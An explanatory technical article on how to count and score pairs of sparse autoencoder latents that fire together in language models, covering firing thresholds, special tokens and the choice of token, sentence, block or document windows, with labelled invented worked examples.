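# Measuring which sparse autoencoder latents fire together

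## What is counted: latents, firings and joint firings

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero at any moment. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, find these lists useful because a single entry often responds to something a person can name, such as a day of the week. Each entry is usually called a latent. A latent fires when its value rises above zero, or above a small threshold the researcher sets.

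Many questions about latents concern pairs of them, such as whether two latents fire on the same words, and whether they do so more often than two unrelated latents would. Answering them starts with counting how often the two fire together, which is easy. Turning that count into a score is harder. Several formulas are in use, and they can rank the same pairs quite differently, mainly because some latents fire thousands of times as often as others.

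### From activations to latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token. In Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 4,096 entries. These entries, or neurons, are poor units of explanation because one neuron may respond in several unrelated contexts. The standard hypothesis for why this happens is superposition, in which the network represents more features (concepts and properties of the text) than the layer has dimensions, and each feature corresponds to a direction in the space instead of a single neuron.

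Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover those directions. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which describes a collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, writes the network as two functions. The encoder takes the activation vector x and computes f = σ(Wx + b), where W is a matrix, b is a vector of constants, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero and leaves none negative. The decoder computes x̂ = Vf + c, which is the sum of the columns of V, weighted by the entries of f, plus a vector of constants c. Training adjusts W, b, V and c to reduce both the squared distance between x and x̂ and the number of non-zero entries in f, with a constant λ setting the weight of the second relative to the first.

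The list f is much longer than x. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with 32,768 or 131,072 latents on the 4,096-entry vectors of Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma-2-2B, autoencoders with about 16,000 latents after each of the 26 layers have 425,984 latents in total, compared with 239,616 neurons in the model's feed-forward blocks, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) notes that Google has since released a second collection of autoencoders for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

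Each latent has a number that varies from token to token (its entry in f) and a direction that stays fixed (its column in V). Counting firings uses only the number. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both the latent and whatever the model itself represents. Lieberum and colleagues keep the two terms separate. The distinction matters because a latent is not guaranteed to match a single feature, and a high score between two latents is sometimes evidence that it does not.

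The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents that fire on a token. It depends heavily on how strongly training penalises activity. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, DeepMind's collection has autoencoders with 16,000 latents each and L0 values from 22 to 445, according to Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, who studied latents that fire together in that model and in GPT-2 Small. The total number of firings counted in that layer can therefore differ twentyfold depending on which autoencoder is used.

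### How unequal the firing rates are

On average, L0 latents fire on each token, so the firing rates of all the latents add up to L0, and the mean rate is L0 divided by the number of latents. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) trained an autoencoder with 20,480 latents and an L0 of 64 on GPT-2 large. Its average latent fires on 0.31% of tokens, or 3,125 in every million.

Individual latents can fire much more or less often than that average. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, describe latents that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, and they call a latent dense if its rate exceeds 0.1. Such latents are few, and when He and colleagues tuned their training, they aimed to keep the share of latents with rates above 0.1 under 2%. They also accepted that about 10% of latents would not fire at all in 100,000 tokens.

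Between these extremes the decline is steep and fairly regular. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports counts on 100,000 unseen tokens for three autoencoders of different sizes. In the middle of the range, firing frequency followed an approximate power law in rank, with exponents between -1.00 and -1.20. With these exponents, the latent that ranks 100th fires 100 to 250 times as often as the one that ranks 10,000th. The rarest latents fired even less often than this power law predicts. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives a tighter fit (R² of 0.982) to a Zipf curve, in which frequency is roughly inversely proportional to rank, as it is for words. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), with counts over 15 million tokens, describes the logarithm of the firing rate as approximately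 Gaussian. The disagreement matters little here, because a broad bell curve on a log scale looks much like a power law over its upper middle, and the rates span several powers of ten under either description.

Latents resemble words to some extent. *Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied BM25, a search formula that gives rare words more weight than common ones, to latents and got competitive search results with almost no change to the formula. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a generator of artificial test data for sparse autoencoders, uses Zipfian firing probabilities by default because of the same resemblance. The resemblance also makes pairs difficult to interpret, because a very common latent fires alongside most others, just as "the" appears beside most words.

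### What people want from co-firing

Some researchers want to find duplicate latents. DeepMind's collection contains more than 30 million learned latents across its layers and models, and Lieberum and colleagues note that many of them probably overlap. Within one autoencoder, two latents that fire on the same tokens are obvious candidates. Dense latents seem to be an exception, since Sun and colleagues did not observe near-identical pairs among them. They did find many antipodal pairs, in which two latents have almost opposite directions and together cover a single line. Such latents should mostly fire on different tokens, so a pair that fires together less often than chance can be as informative as one that fires together more often.

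Another aim is to find a narrow latent nested inside a broad one. Clarke et al. illustrate this with an imagined classifier of fruit. Latents for "peach" and "plum" would each fire alongside both "fleshy fruit" and "large pit", while "grape" and "tomato" would fire alongside "fleshy fruit" only, so a researcher could infer the classification from which latents fire together. This requires the broad and narrow latents to be in the same autoencoder, and they may not be. He et al. found a latent specific to Brexit in their wider autoencoder, but the closest match in the smaller ones was a general latent for historical movements.

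Co-firing can also indicate that a group of latents jointly represents one concept. The clearest case in the work of Clarke and colleagues is a cluster in Gemma-2-2b that fires on the token "of". One latent fires throughout the cluster, another marks "some of", and a third marks "all of". On "most of", the "some of" and "all of" latents fire together, and the "all of" latent becomes relatively stronger as the text moves from "many of" to "almost all of". Examining either latent alone would not reveal that the autoencoder has a code for "most of".

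Latents that represent the same concept need not fire together. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study concepts that vary along a continuous range, such as years, colours or temperatures. An autoencoder may represent such a concept with a few latents that all fire on every value, or it may divide the range into patches with one latent for each, in which case the latents will seldom fire on the same token. They found that autoencoders trained on Llama-3.1-8B fall between these two cases, with redundant latents that partly overlap.

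Some studies count joint firings over longer stretches of text to find latents that share a topic. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) counted latents as firing together if both fired anywhere within the same 256 tokens, across 50,000 documents. Sorting the latents into two groups by these counts separated those active on code and mathematics from those active on English prose. Sorting them into three mainly split the prose group into latents active on short messages and dialogue and latents active on long scientific papers. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) uses sentences as the window to find which concepts within a chosen domain recur together in a corpus.

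Co-firing also has more practical uses. Steering, which means changing a model's output by pushing its activations along a latent's direction, often has unintended effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) includes co-firing rates among the statistics it computes for a latent before anyone steers with it. Levinson uses co-firing to evaluate the autoencoder itself, arguing that latents that each represent a single thing should be nearly independent.

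A latent for "Friday" and one for times of day may fire in the same sentences because newspapers print days and times together. This does not show whether the model represents them as one thing. Bhalla and colleagues criticize raw co-firing counts for mixing latents that jointly encode a concept with latents for concepts that merely appear together in the data. Their other criticism is about frequency, which a small table can illustrate.

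### The two-by-two table

Take two latents, i and j, and N tokens of text. On each token exactly one of four things happens: both fire, only i fires, only j fires, or neither does. Write n(i) for the number of tokens on which i fires, n(j) for the same total for j, and n(i,j) for the number on which both fire. The four cells are then:

| | j fires | j does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **i fires** | n(i,j) | n(i) − n(i,j) | n(i) |
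| **i does not fire** | n(j) − n(i,j) | N − n(i) − n(j) + n(i,j) | N − n(i) |
| **Total** | n(j) | N − n(j) | N |

The top left cell is the joint count. The totals along the right and bottom, called the margins, describe each latent on its own. The joint count, each latent's firing count and N determine the whole table, so a researcher needs to store only those four numbers.

One pass over the text gives all the counts. The encoder is applied to the model's activations, and the results go into a matrix B with a row for each token and a column for each latent. An entry is 1 if the latent fires on that token and 0 otherwise. The product BᵀB has each latent's firing count on the diagonal and the joint counts off it. Counts from separate batches can be added together. BᵀB is large because of the number of pairs, which is nearly 210 million for Levinson's 20,480 latents.

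Language models insert special tokens to mark where a sequence begins and ends. In Gemma-2-2b, Clarke and colleagues found that firings on the opening marker alone were enough to create strong co-firing, so they left special tokens out of the count, N. DeepMind had excluded the same tokens when it trained these autoencoders, which meant the latents had never learned to represent them.

What should the joint count be if the two latents have nothing to do with each other? Latent i fires with probability n(i)/N and latent j with probability n(j)/N. If the firings are independent, both occur on a token with the product of these probabilities, and over N tokens the expected count is

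N × n(i)/N × n(j)/N = n(i) × n(j) / N.

If two latents fired independently, their expected joint firing rate would be the product of their individual firing rates. Clarke and colleagues compared observed co-firing with this product for GPT-2 Small autoencoders of seven widths, from 768 to 49,152 latents. The observed rates spread more widely than independence predicts, with many pairs firing together less often than expected and some more often. The excess shrank as the autoencoders grew, which suggests that finer-grained latents fire more independently.

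### Four pairs

Suppose a count over 1,000,000 tokens found the following four pairs of latents. The numbers are invented, but the rates are within the range seen in real autoencoders.

| Pair | i fires | j fires | Both fire | Only i | Only j | Neither | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 810,000 | 10,000 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 999,850 | 0.01 |
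| C | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 0 | 900,000 | 100 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 999,981 | 0.0001 |

Each latent in pair A fires on a tenth of the tokens, which is at the edge of what Sun and colleagues call dense. By chance alone, the two would be expected to fire together on a hundredth of the tokens, or 10,000, which is exactly their joint count. Judging by these counts alone, the two latents are unrelated.

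B is a pair of rare latents that share half their firings. By chance, they would fire together about once in a hundred samples of this size. In C, the narrow latent fires only when the broad one does, as a "plum" latent would fire only alongside a "fleshy fruit" latent. The latents in D fire together on one token, which is also far above the expected count, but a single token is weak evidence.

Ranking the pairs by raw joint count gives the order A, C, B, D. Pair A comes first although it is the only pair with no association, and its count is ten times that of C and two hundred times that of B. More text would not change this order, because all four joint counts would grow in proportion. B would also stay far below A however strongly its latents were associated, because a joint count cannot exceed the smaller of the two firing counts. Even if B's latents were perfect duplicates, their joint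 count would be only 100.

A real autoencoder has many pairs like A. If 2% of 32,768 latents fired on more than a tenth of tokens, the upper limit that He and colleagues set themselves, there would be 655 such latents and about 214,000 pairs among them, each with an expected count above 10,000 per million tokens. A list ranked by raw joint count would have many pages of these pairs before the first pair like B. Bhalla and colleagues make the same complaint, that latents that fire almost everywhere dominate the raw counts because they fire together with everything.

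## Deciding when a latent counts as firing

The encoder gives each latent a number on every token, and a firing threshold converts that number into the yes or no used in the two-by-two table. The firing counts for the four invented pairs were given, but in a real autoencoder the counts depend on the threshold, and so does every score computed from them.

### What a yes or no leaves out

Binary records are convenient because summing them gives every count in the table. They also keep a few very large activations from dominating the total.

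The alternative is to keep the strengths. Write a(i,t) for the strength of latent i on token t. The cosine similarity of two latents is then

Σ a(i,t) × a(j,t) / √( Σ a(i,t)² × Σ a(j,t)² ),

with each sum running over all tokens. The Pearson correlation is the same formula after subtracting each latent's mean. Both formulas also accept zeros and ones, and the correlation of two binary columns is the phi coefficient, one of the standard association measures. Earlier work at Anthropic used the cosine of activations to match latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, preferred the cosine between decoder columns, which costs less to compute. For two GPT-2 Small autoencoders with 768 and 1,536 latents, the two cosines agreed well (R² of 0.87) where the decoder cosine exceeded 0.5. The decoder cosine ignores the text, however,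 so it cannot detect latents that fire together while pointing in unrelated directions.

The "some of" and "all of" latents that Clarke and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2b, whose relative strength tracks quantity, are a good example of what a binary record loses. Suppose the strengths on four tokens were these (the numbers are invented):

| Phrase | "some of" latent | "all of" latent |
|---|---|---|
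| many of | 8 | 2 |
| most of | 6 | 4 |
| most of | 4 | 6 |
| almost all of | 2 | 8 |

Both latents fire in every row, so the binary record is the same throughout. If we add 996 tokens on which neither fires, the two binary columns have a correlation of 1. The correlation of the strengths over the same 1,000 tokens is 0.67, which is still high because both latents are at zero on the 996 added tokens. Over the original four tokens alone, it is −1, since one latent weakens exactly as the other strengthens. Finding this trade-off therefore requires correlating the strengths over only the tokens on which both latents fire.

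Clarke and colleagues also found two latents in layer 0 of the same model whose activation strength corresponds to the value of a number word, from "two" to "ten". Counting only whether these latents fire loses the difference in strength between "two" and "ten".

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues more generally that showing a latent fires if and only if some concept is present does not fully explain the latent. A researcher must also explain why it fired as strongly as it did, or argue that the strength doesn't matter. The paper tests whether strength matters for a model's own internal values by using a step function to replace each value with either the average of the values below a threshold or the average of those above it, then measuring how well the model still does its task. The researchers tried thresholds a quarter, half and three quarters of the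 way between the lowest and highest values observed. One could test an autoencoder similarly by replacing every firing with that latent's average strength and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes.

Some evidence suggests that binary codes can be adequate. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports no significant difference in reconstruction loss between an autoencoder with binary codes and its baselines. But that autoencoder learned its binary code from the start, so training could spread a quantity over several latents. If a researcher instead discards the activation strengths of an ordinary autoencoder after training, its latents have not been trained to compensate.

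For ordinary latents, the most direct evidence that strength matters comes from Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They sorted each latent's activations into ten equal groups by strength. They gave Llama 3.1 70B five passages that activated the same latent, four from one group and one from another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. If strength carried no information, the model would be right about 20% of the time. It was right 51% of the time when four passages came from the strongest group and one from the weakest, but only around 13% of the time with four weak passages and one strong one. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents cannot be both binary and monosemantic (responsive to one thing only). The test cannot determine which property fails, since a latent might represent something that comes in degrees, or its weak firings might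 respond to something else.

Losing the activation strengths is usually acceptable for measuring whether two latents fire together, but not for studying what they jointly encode, so the strengths are worth keeping wherever both latents fire.

### Above zero

The simplest rule counts a latent as firing when its activation is above zero. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) defines an active latent this way, as do Leask and colleagues. The rule's meaning depends on the encoder's activation function σ, which is commonly one of four types.

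| Autoencoder | A latent's value stays above zero if |
|---|---|
| ReLU | it is positive |
| TopK | it is among the k largest on that token |
| BatchTopK, in training | it is among the n × k largest in a batch of n tokens |
| BatchTopK, after training | it exceeds one threshold that all latents share |
| JumpReLU | it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent |

In a ReLU autoencoder, any positive activation counts as firing, however small. Training usually penalises the sum of the activations, which makes them smaller as well as fewer. A threshold of zero then groups faint firings with strong ones.

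With TopK, exactly k latents fire on every token, or fewer if the encoder produces fewer than k positive values. A token with k firing latents adds k(k − 1)/2 joint firings to the table, whatever the token is. When k is 32, that is 496. A latent can also stop firing on a token because another latent became stronger, even if its own value did not change.

JumpReLU autoencoders, including DeepMind's collection for Gemma 2, learn a separate firing threshold for each latent during training. The encoder sets any activation below that threshold to zero, which removes the faint values, so "above zero" is a reasonable default for these autoencoders.

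### One value for every latent

Some researchers use a fixed threshold above zero. Clarke and colleagues required an activation above 1.5 in GPT-2 Small, to reduce noise. Li and colleagues required a value above 1 in an autoencoder for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 41. Since that autoencoder already applies a learned threshold to each latent, the extra rule affects only latents whose learned threshold is below 1.

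A fixed threshold is appropriate only if a given strength means the same thing in every latent. If one latent typically fires at a strength of 20 and another at 2, a threshold of 1.5 removes almost none of the first latent's firings but may remove a third of the second's. This lowers the second latent's firing rate and its joint counts with every partner, regardless of how the two latents are related.

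The unit of strength is partly a convention, because doubling a latent's value and halving its column in the decoder matrix V leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Strengths are therefore comparable only if all the columns have the same length. Some training methods fix that length at one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty on activations just by rescaling the columns. A latent's strength is then the distance by which it moves the reconstruction. This makes strengths comparable within one autoencoder, but 1.5 in one model is still not equivalent to 1.5 in another. Levinson measured an average length of 133.3 for the activation vectors at layer 20 of GPT-2 large, with a standard deviation of 224.6. If an encoder receives those vectors unscaled, 1.5 is about 1% of the average length. In a layer with shorter vectors, 1.5 is a much stricter threshold.

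Raising the threshold can remove real firings as well as noise. In their main experiment, Paulo and Belrose combined four passages that activated a latent at similar strength with a fifth that did not activate it. Across 56 latents, human judges identified the fifth passage 65% of the time, and 78% when the other four came from the strongest groups. Accuracy was lower for passages from the weakest group, by up to 20%, but still well above the 20% expected from guessing. For the most interpretable latents, it stayed above 75% even in the weaker groups. Many weak firings are therefore real, though harder to interpret. However, these were TopK autoencoders with k at 32, which kept only the 32 largest values on each token. The faint values that a ReLU autoencoder keeps could well be noisier.

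*From What to How* (2025), a study of the vision model CLIP, compared how well three properties of a latent correlate with its interpretability: its average activation on its top five images, its average over the whole dataset, and its firing rate. The top-five average had the strongest correlation. If language models are similar, the weak latents that lose the most firings under a fixed threshold will tend to be less interpretable. That would be a reason to drop them from the analysis, since keeping them with a fraction of their firings gives them misleading margins.

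### A threshold for each latent

One remedy is to set each latent's threshold from its own activations. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* does this for sentences. It scores a latent in each sentence by its strongest activation on any token, and counts the latent as present if that score exceeds a threshold calibrated on the latent's own distribution of sentence scores. It also adds safeguards for rare latents, whose distributions contain few values. Whether a latent counts as present does not depend on how its score compares with those of other latents, as it would under TopK.

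This kind of calibration can erase the differences in firing rate that the expected count is meant to correct for. If the threshold is the 90th percentile of a latent's scores over all sentences, the researcher has fixed every latent's firing rate at about 10%. A latent with a non-zero score in only one sentence in a thousand can reach that rate only if zeros count as firings. Taking the percentile over the latent's non-zero scores avoids this. For example, dropping the weakest 10% of each latent's firings lowers all firing rates by the same proportion, so their ratios stay the same.

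Another option is to set the threshold at a fraction of the latent's maximum activation, but that maximum depends on a single token. It never falls as the sample grows, so the same latent can have a higher threshold after ten million tokens than after one million.

### BatchTopK: when firing depends on the other tokens

BatchTopK autoencoders need more care. Bussmann and colleagues designed them so that the number of firing latents could vary with the content of the token. In training, the steps for a batch of n tokens are:

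1. The encoder computes a value for every latent on every token and sets negative values to zero.
2. All these values go into one pool. The n × k largest survive and the rest become zero.
3. The decoder reconstructs each token's activation vector from whatever survived on that token.

Each batch held 4,096 tokens. With k at 32 and 12,288 latents, 131,072 of the batch's roughly 50 million values are kept. That averages 32 per token, but some tokens had only one firing latent and others had more than 80.

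The pooling is a problem for counting pairs because whether two latents both fire on a token can depend on the other tokens in the batch. With k = 1 and batches of two tokens, two values survive in each batch. Suppose that on one token, latent i has the value 2.0 and latent j has 1.8. If the other token has no value above 1.0, both i and j survive, and the pair gains a joint firing. If the other token has values of 5.0 and 4.0, neither survives. The language model's activations on the first token are identical in both cases, so shuffling the text can change the joint counts even when those activations stay the same.

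After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the pool with a single threshold θ, which they set by averaging the smallest surviving value in each of several batches. A value then survives if it exceeds θ, regardless of what else is in the batch. This remains the usual procedure. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly estimates its threshold from training statistics, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the same switch to a global threshold.

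A global θ makes firing reproducible, but it can change how often a latent fires compared with training. In training, the lowest surviving value varied from batch to batch, so a latent whose values cluster around θ fired in some batches and not in others. With a fixed θ, each of those values either always counts or never does. The change has little effect on latents that mostly fire far above θ.

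Levinson therefore calibrated one threshold per latent. Levinson ran the autoencoder with BatchTopK over 5 million tokens, recorded how often each latent fired, and looked for the threshold that the latent's pre-activation (its value before the encoder sets anything to zero) would exceed equally often. In effect, if a latent fired on 12,000 tokens under BatchTopK, its threshold goes between its 12,000th and 12,001st largest pre-activations. Levinson then applied the fixed thresholds to 35 million fresh tokens to count joint firings.

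Levinson calls this an equal-error-rate criterion because, when the two totals are equal, the number of tokens on which the latent fires only under the fixed threshold equals the number on which it fires only under BatchTopK. The procedure therefore preserves the margins, at least on the calibration text. It may not preserve the joint count, because the tokens that latent i gains need not be the tokens that latent j gains.

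The threshold is also less reliable for rare latents. The average latent fires about 15,600 times in 5 million tokens, which is plenty for setting a threshold. A latent that fires once per million tokens would fire only about five times in that sample, so different calibration text could change its threshold considerably.

### Special tokens

The marker that opens a sequence can distort the counts under any of these rules. A language model of this kind processes text from left to right, so the marker has no earlier context. Its activation vector is therefore the same in every sequence that begins with it, and the same latents fire there every time.

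If sequences are 128 tokens long and each begins with a marker, a million tokens contain about 7,800 markers. Suppose two unrelated latents each fire on every marker and on 3,125 ordinary tokens, the average rate in Levinson's autoencoder. They fire together on about 7,810 tokens, only about 10 of which are ordinary. The count expected by chance is about 119, so the pair seems to fire together 65 times as often as expected. Without the markers, the observed and expected counts are both about 10.

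Until Clarke and colleagues excluded the beginning-of-sequence, end-of-sequence and padding tokens in Gemma-2-2b, their automatic search for a pair cutoff settled on a very high value. GPT-2 Small did not have this problem because its autoencoders were trained on data without the beginning-of-sequence token. Other autoencoders may fire very little on that token. Bussmann and colleagues found that it had the fewest firing latents of any token in their BatchTopK model, whereas a TopK autoencoder would have assigned it the full k latents.

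The exclusion has to apply to all four numbers in the table: N, the two firing counts and the joint count. Removing the markers from the joint count alone would leave the expected count too high and make related latents look unrelated. Matching the marker itself is safer than skipping the first position, because a marker can also appear mid-passage. One of the Gemma passages that Clarke and colleagues print runs from the end of one document through an opening marker into the next. Where the window is a sentence and the score is a maximum, the exclusion must come before the maximum, because a single firing on a marker would make the latent count as present in the whole sentence.

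### How much the threshold matters for one pair

In an invented example with 1,000,000 tokens, latent i tends to fire strongly and latent j weakly. The table gives their counts at a threshold of zero, at a fixed threshold of 1.5, and after dropping the weakest 10% of each latent's firings. Lift is the joint count divided by the expected count. The Jaccard index is the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does.

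| Rule | i fires | j fires | Both fire | Expected count | Lift | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero | 2,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 2.00 | 200 | 0.15 |
| Above 1.5 | 1,800 | 200 | 150 | 0.36 | 417 | 0.08 |
| Weakest 10% dropped | 1,800 | 900 | 370 | 1.62 | 228 | 0.16 |

The fixed threshold removes a tenth of i's firings and four fifths of j's, and the joint count falls from 400 to 150. Lift doubles while the Jaccard index nearly halves, so the pair looks more closely associated by lift but less so by Jaccard. Under the per-latent rule, both scores stay close to their original values.

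As a baseline for interpreting such shifts, suppose a threshold keeps a share p of i's firings and a share q of j's, and whether a firing survives is independent of the other latent. The joint count and the expected count are then both multiplied by p × q, so lift doesn't change. In the second row p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, so the baseline predicts 400 × 0.18 = 72 joint firings. The observed count is 150, about twice that. The strong firings of these latents coincide more often than their weak ones, which suggests that the association is real and that some of the weak firings reflect something else. If the joint count had fallen well below 72, the association would have rested mainly on weak firings.

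The same comparison can check a whole analysis with one pass over the text if you store the non-zero activations (for an L0 of 64, that is 64 million numbers per million tokens). You can then recompute the counts after dropping the weakest 10%, 25% and 50% of each latent's firings, and again at any fixed threshold you are considering. At each setting, you rank the pairs by the chosen measure and record how many of the original top 1,000 remain. Some pairs will drop out through sampling alone, because it reshuffles close scores. To measure this effect, you can split the text into two halves, rank the pairs in each half at the original threshold, and compare the two lists. If raising the threshold changes the top 1,000 no more than switching halves does, the choice of threshold does not determine the result. If it changes the list far more, the pairs that drop out are worth examining by hand,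 starting with the passages where either latent fires weakly.

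## Choosing the window: token, sentence, block or document

Counting joint firings requires choosing a window as well as a firing threshold. The window is the stretch of text within which two firings count as joint. All the tables so far have used a single token. With a wider window, such as a sentence, a block of fixed length or a whole document, a latent counts as present if it fires on at least one token in the window, and N becomes the number of windows. Widening the window changes what a high score means and can move the score of two unrelated latents from almost 0 to almost 1.

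### What each window measures

Two latents that fire on the same token help reconstruct the same activation vector, so the token is the right window for asking whether latents jointly describe something. For example, Clarke and colleagues found "some of" and "all of" latents that can together encode "most of" only because both fire on the same "of".

Same-token counts still partly reflect the topic of the text, because a model's vector for one token carries a lot of information about the text before it. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) projected each token's vector onto the space spanned by the vectors of earlier tokens, and found that a context of 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance. A latent for legal prose, for example, may fire on most tokens of a contract, and it would then share tokens with every other latent that fires there.

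Token windows can also miss real associations. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that latents for concepts commonly fire at scattered positions across a passage instead of on adjacent tokens. Two latents that respond to the same theme may therefore almost never fire on the same token. A sentence or block window that contains several firings of each will show the association. The same paper trains its autoencoder on activation vectors averaged over a whole span, so the window is fixed before there are any latents to count.

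Document windows mostly capture what kind of text a document is. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 documents from the Pile, a large mixed corpus, through Llama 3.3 70B and kept each latent's strongest activation in each document. Latents for question-and-answer text tended to fire in the same documents as latents for software, because the Pile contains many Stack Exchange threads. Latents for biography tended to fire in the same documents as latents for category lists, because Wikipedia articles about people end with category lists. These findings help someone audit the corpus, but they are weak evidence about how the model represents software or biography.

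Li and colleagues wanted to find latents that fire together within the same document. A single token was too fine a resolution for that, so they chose 256-token blocks as a compromise.

### How fast unrelated latents start to overlap

If a latent fires with probability p on each token, independently of the other tokens, it fires at least once in a share P = 1 − (1 − p)^L of windows of L tokens. Two unrelated latents with the same rate both fire in a share P² of windows, and at least one of them fires in a share 2P − P². Their Jaccard index is the ratio of these two shares, P / (2 − P).

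| Window | Present, p = 0.01 | Jaccard | Present, p = 0.001 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 1% | 0.005 | 0.1% | 0.0005 |
| 20-token sentence | 18% | 0.10 | 2% | 0.01 |
| 256-token block | 92% | 0.86 | 23% | 0.13 |
| 1,024-token document | 100% | 1.00 | 64% | 0.47 |

The latents in the table are unrelated, but at a rate of 0.01 they look almost identical once the window reaches 256 tokens, because each is present in nearly every window. This effect is called saturation. A latent is present in half of all windows when L is about 0.69 / p, which is 69 tokens at a rate of 0.01 and 693 at a rate of 0.001. Levinson's average latent, with a rate of 0.31%, would be present in 55% of 256-token blocks.

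Lift, by contrast, stays at 1 for unrelated latents at every width because it divides by the expected count. But the share of windows in which two latents both fire cannot exceed P, so lift cannot exceed 1/P when both have the same rate. At a rate of 0.01 per token, perfect duplicates have a lift of 100 by token and 1.08 by block. Using lift on saturated blocks therefore avoids the false associations but misses most of the real ones, because the joint counts contain too little information to distinguish duplicates from unrelated latents.

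### Why real latents saturate more slowly

The formula assumes that firings are spread evenly through the text, but real firings tend to come in bursts. A latent for chess may fire thirty times in an article about chess, perhaps all within two or three blocks, and never in the next thousand documents.

The share of windows in which a latent fires, P, depends on how clustered its firings are. A latent fires pL times per window on average, so if it fires b times on average in the windows where it is present, P = pL / b. At a rate of 0.01 and a window of 256 tokens, pL is 2.56. With independent firings, b is 2.77 and P is the 92% in the table. If the latent instead fires 20 times in each block where it appears, P is 13%, and the Jaccard index of two unrelated latents of this kind is 0.07 instead of 0.86.

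Two latents with the same token firing rate can have very different block-level margins. A comma latent fires evenly across the text, so as blocks get longer, the fraction in which it fires approaches 1 about as fast as its token rate predicts, while a chess latent's firings cluster in fewer blocks. You have to count blocks to get the block-level margins, because token rates alone don't determine them. Computing b for each latent takes no extra pass over the text and shows which latents are bursty.

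Linguists have long known that a word is more likely to appear in a document if it has already appeared there. The computational linguist Kenneth Church measured this effect in 2000. If a name such as "Noriega" occurs in a share p of documents, and a second mention were no more likely than the first, a share p² of documents would contain it twice. Church found a share closer to p/2. For a name found in one document in a thousand, that is one document in two thousand rather than one in a million. Latents that respond to names and subjects should also tend to recur within a document.

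Neuroscientists see a related effect when they compare the activity of two brain cells. The correlation between the cells' spike counts usually grows as the counting window lengthens from a few milliseconds to several hundred, because a very short window separates related spikes that are slightly offset. Neuroscientists report the window along with the correlation, and a co-firing score also needs to be reported with its window.

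The closest evidence for latents is in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, which tracks the activation vector after a latent fires. At that moment, the vector's projection onto the latent's direction rises above its average. The researchers measured what fraction of this rise remained after a given number of further tokens in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. As a control, they joined sentences from different documents, which keeps each sentence intact but removes the continuing subject. The rise faded more slowly in the natural documents, so part of it comes from the document's subject. Its duration varied widely between latents.

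A raised projection may stay below the firing threshold, so it does not necessarily mean the latent fired a second time. The experiment makes bursts more plausible but does not measure their size, which is another reason to compute b directly.

Differences between latents are another reason not to use one window for all of them. The paper's autoencoder gives each latent a state that shrinks by a learned factor λ on every token unless the latent fires again. The state halves in about 7 tokens when λ is 0.9, 69 tokens when it is 0.99, and 693 tokens at the paper's upper limit of 0.999. Most latents learned short timescales, and a small group learned long ones. Learned timescales could set a separate window for each latent, but a pair with very different timescales would still need a rule for which one to use.

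### Windows of unequal length

Sentences and documents vary in length, which can make unrelated latents look associated. Suppose half the documents in a corpus have 100 tokens and half have 10,000, and two latents each fire independently on one token in a thousand. Each is present in 9.5% of the short documents and practically all of the long ones. Overall, each is present in 55% of documents and both are present in 50%, compared with the 30% expected if their presence were independent. Their phi coefficient is 0.83, only because both are more likely to appear in long documents.

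Sentences also vary in length, though less than documents do. The variation is worse in code and tables, where sentence splitters can produce very long "sentences". Blocks of fixed length avoid this problem, but a boundary can fall between two related firings. For firings d tokens apart, this happens with probability d/L, where L is the block length, so 256-token blocks separate about 8% of the pairs that are 20 tokens apart. A document's last block is usually shorter than the rest and is best dropped.

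Li and colleagues also took only one context of at most 1,024 tokens from each document, so no document contributed more than four blocks. Without a cap, one very long document can supply hundreds of blocks on the same subject, and the latents that fire in it will look associated across the whole corpus.

Keeping one document to a context also prevents latents from carrying over between documents, which can happen when people join documents end to end to fill a model's context. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes autoencoders trained so that some latents stay steady from token to token. To test them, the researchers joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopaedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. Most of the strongest latents switched on and off at the joins, but some kept firing in later, unrelated text. In a joined context, such a latent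 fires together with the latents for whatever the next document contains. Cutting the windows at document boundaries does not prevent this, because the latent is still firing in the next document.

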